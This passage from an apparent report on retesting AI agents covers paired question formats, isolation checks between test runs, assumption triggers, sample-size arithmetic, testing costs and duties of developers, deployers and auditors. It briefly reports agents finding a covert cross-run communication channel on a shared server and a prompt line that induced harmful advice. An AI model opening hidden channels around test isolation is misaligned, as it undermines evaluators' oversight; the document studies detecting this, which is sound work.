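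### Asking the same question in two formats

In question-based tests, evaluators can ask each question once with answer options and once without. If the two scores agree, a scaffold that drops the options is less likely to change the result. A large gap, like those Gringras measured, indicates that the score depends on the format.

Paired formats remove the need to assume that the scaffold preserves the answer format, but they require both scoring methods to be equally strict. Having the same people mark a sample of answers in both formats would be a good check. The method takes little effort for a bank of questions but doesn't help much with an agent's actions, because an action such as making a payment has no multiple-choice version.

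### Testing groups and checking that runs stay apart

Hagag and colleagues found no layout that was safest in every environment, so a team of agents needs its own test. Evaluators give the whole team a task and score what the team does. Agents in a team must be able to communicate as they would in use, but nothing may pass between teams in different runs. Each team counts as one observation, so 50 teams of 20 agents give evaluators 50 observations, not 1,000.

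After the message boards of July 2026, evaluators should verify this isolation. The standard proposed by Lacoste and colleagues includes a stress test that runs many tasks at once and checks that they stay isolated and reset reliably. Benchmarks that pass get a badge in a public registry. This should catch accidental leaks, but it may not catch a channel like the one OpenAI's agents found on a server they needed for ordinary work.

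For a stricter check, evaluators could plant a different harmless string in each team's workspace, then search every other team's logs and all shared servers for it. They could also tell some agents to try to contact other runs. Neither check would prove that no channel exists, but together they would probably reveal a large one.

Group tests replace the assumption that safe members make a safe team with the assumption that the test group resembles the real one. The airline can test its own agents together, but it has to use a stand-in for the travel agency's agent, and the stand-in may behave quite differently from the real agent.

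### Tying assumptions to triggers

Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts review developers' lists of assumptions, but they don't specify which events should reopen a justification, so one that was sound in March could still be on file in September, after the system had changed. The airline could fix this by giving each assumption a trigger:

| Assumption | Event that triggers a retest | What to repeat |
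|---|---|---|
| The router sends about 70% of messages to the small model | The share moves by more than 5 points, or the router changes | Tests through the router |
| The assistant can pay refunds but not change fares | Any new tool or permission | Outcome tests for that tool |
| The weights and prompts are the ones tested | A supplier's notice, an alarm from endpoint monitoring, or a prompt edit | The comparison with the old version |
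| Customers' notes don't change its behaviour | Three months, or a change in how it stores notes | Tests with a copy of real notes, without names |
| Test runs are separate | A planted string appears in another run | All affected runs |
| A person approves refunds above $200 | A higher limit or no approval | Payment tests without the person |

The last row reflects the Princeton comment's point that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone.

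Even trivial-looking prompt edits belong on the list. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, gave four models examples of reckless financial advice and then asked unrelated questions, including one about a child with a possible peanut allergy. With the examples alone, Gemini-3-flash gave no harmful answers in 18 attempts. After they added one line telling it to prioritise the pattern in the examples, it gave 15. Claude-3-haiku went from none to 2. The samples are small and the models old, but an engineer might add a similar line just to keep the assistant's tone consistent.

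This design removes the assumption that the configuration stays fixed, but it adds the assumption that somebody notices each trigger, which is doubtful when a supplier changes a model without announcing it. Jackson and Khan run automated tests every night on a data analysis agent to catch harm from changes to prompts, models or tools. Nightly tests are a useful backup because they don't depend on anyone reporting a change. The airline should hide some test items from its engineers so that they can't tune the agent to the cases that fail.

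### How many items a retest needs

Suppose the airline wants to replace its assistant's scaffold, and the current version responds safely to 90% of test items. It adopts a 2-point equivalence margin, as Gringras did. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a scaffold that is really 2 points worse, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of passing one that is equally safe. If it tests each scaffold on a separate random sample, the number of items in each sample is

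*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ² = 8.57 × 0.18 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,850

*p* is the 90% baseline and δ is the 2-point margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, and the 1.282 from the 20% chance of wrongly failing an equally safe scaffold, split into 10% at each end of the margin. If the airline would accept an improvement of more than 2 points, it could use 0.842 instead of 1.282 and would need about 2,780 items.

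The calculation assumes the two scaffolds are really equal. If the new one is 1 point worse, which is still within the margin, an 80% chance of passing takes about 11,600 items per sample.

Testing both scaffolds on the same items can need far fewer. Items that both scaffolds handle safely, or both handle unsafely, don't contribute to the difference, so the formula becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / δ²

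where *d* is the share of items on which the scaffolds disagree.

| Share of items with different results | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,070 |
| 10% | 2,140 |
| 18% | 3,850 |

If two scaffolds each fail on 10% of items and their failures are independent, they disagree on 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). In that case, pairing doesn't reduce the number of items the test needs. Pairing does reduce it when both scaffolds tend to fail on the same items.

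Random variation between runs limits the saving. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing each item, two runs will differ on 18% of the items on average. The airline should therefore run the old scaffold twice on a few hundred items before deciding how many items it needs.

Suppose it then tests 1,100 items. The old scaffold is safe on 990 of them. The new one fails on 28 of those but is safe on 24 that the old one failed, so it is safe on 986 in total. The difference is −0.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.4 to +0.7, so the new scaffold passes.

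Someone should still read the 28 new failures. If they are payments to the wrong passengers and the 24 old failures were rude replies, the airline should reject the change. Severe harms need their own limit, which can take fewer runs to test. If the airline sees no wrong payments in 299 independent runs, it can be 95% confident that they occur in less than 1% of runs.

If a benchmark has 212 tasks, each run once, and results differ on 5% of them, the smallest margin that meets the same standards is about 4.5 points.

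### Retesting without delaying urgent fixes

Strict retesting can slow down fixes. If the assistant starts paying refunds twice, customers and the airline lose money while engineers wait for a test of the repair. This is a good reason to treat urgent repairs differently, but not to skip the test.

The airline could let staff withdraw a permission or restore an earlier version right after a short test of the most serious harms, and run the full comparison later. A change that adds a permission would have to wait for the full comparison. The later test still matters when a permission is withdrawn, because that can also cause trouble. For example, the assistant might keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay. El Filali and Bedar likewise want evaluation results to govern both deployment and rollback decisions.

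The delay needn't be long. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations on HAL from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so reviewing the failures may take longer than running the tests.

### The cost of 180 configurations

The airline has one assistant to test, but a company that sells assistants to many airlines has more to test. If it offers 5 models, 4 scaffolds, 3 tool sets and 3 memory settings, customers can choose among 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations. A sixth model would add 36.

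Kapoor and colleagues report that HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later calculated a total of about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, each of an agent on a benchmark, and attributed the difference to evaluations added since the original report. The original figure therefore seems sound.

At $1.84 a run, testing one configuration on 1,070 items costs about $2,000, and testing all 180 costs about $355,000. With 3,850 items per configuration, the total is nearly $1.3 million. Running every item five times would multiply either total by five. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports more than $120,000 in model fees for a study with 4,025 combinations of task, models and scaffold, but few companies would pay that much after every update.

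Costs also vary widely around the average. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in another, though the accuracies differed by only two percentage points. A refund conversation may well cost less than the average HAL task, but building the dummy airline would cost extra.

### Choosing which configurations to test

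The seller could test only some of the 180:

| Choice | Configurations | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 5 | $10,000 | Misses dangerous configurations that few customers use |
| Riskiest | 5 | $10,000 | Depends on guessing the risks correctly |
| Designed subset | 20 | $39,000 | Misses most combinations of three settings |
| All | 180 | $355,000 | Cost |

Testing the most used configurations is the best way to estimate how many customers will have problems. If five configurations handle 80% of requests, the seller can test the setups behind most of its traffic for about $10,000. But the other 20% may include requests to the only customer's assistant that can issue unlimited refunds.

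Testing the riskiest configurations covers that customer, provided the seller can tell which ones they are. Permissions are a fairly reliable guide to risk, because an assistant without a payment tool can't make a wrong payment. Layout is a poor guide, because the safest layout in one environment may be the least safe in another.

A designed subset tests every pair of settings together at least once. Five models and four scaffolds make 20 pairs, so the seller needs at least 20 configurations, and 20 well-chosen ones also cover every pair involving the tool and memory settings. These tests can reveal a model that behaves badly in a particular scaffold. But the 180 possible configurations contain 201 combinations of three settings, and 20 configurations can include at most 80 of them.

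Changing one setting at a time can be misleading, though it would take only 12 configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A tester who changed only the time limit on a poorly informed agent with a small model would have concluded that time didn't matter.

The seller could reasonably test the designed subset once, then retest the most used configurations and any with dangerous permissions after each relevant change. It could also stop offering untested configurations, which would incur no model fees.

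### Who could test what

Reynolds divides the work between developer and deployer, so a developer doesn't have to test products it can't see. An outside auditor can do some of the work too.

| | Model developer | Deployer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best placed to test | The model in varied scaffolds, with and without safeguards | The actual product, with its tools, permissions and stored notes | Samples of both, the isolation of runs and the accuracy of records |
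| Hard to see | What customers build | Unannounced changes to the model | Whatever the companies withhold |
| Should pass on | Item-level results, version changes and assumptions | Failures that seem to come from the model | Disputed assumptions and failed checks |

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides the duties of providers and deployers in much the same way. It reserves independent assessment for cases where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. These criteria probably cover an agent that makes large payments but not one that suggests seats.

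Small deployers may say they can't afford their share. If the airline has kept item-level results for its old scaffold, a paired retest of 1,070 items costs about $2,000 in model fees. Building the dummy database and payment server is likely to cost much more, so a developer or industry group could help most by providing shared versions that each airline fills with its own fares and rules.

An auditor is also useful when no single company can see the whole system. The airline and the travel agency could each connect their agent to the auditor's test environment through a common protocol, without showing each other their prompts or customer data. The auditor would run the two agents together and check the resulting bookings and payments. It would still need to confirm that each company had connected the agent it really uses, for example by replaying a sample of recent customer requests and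 comparing the results with the company's records.
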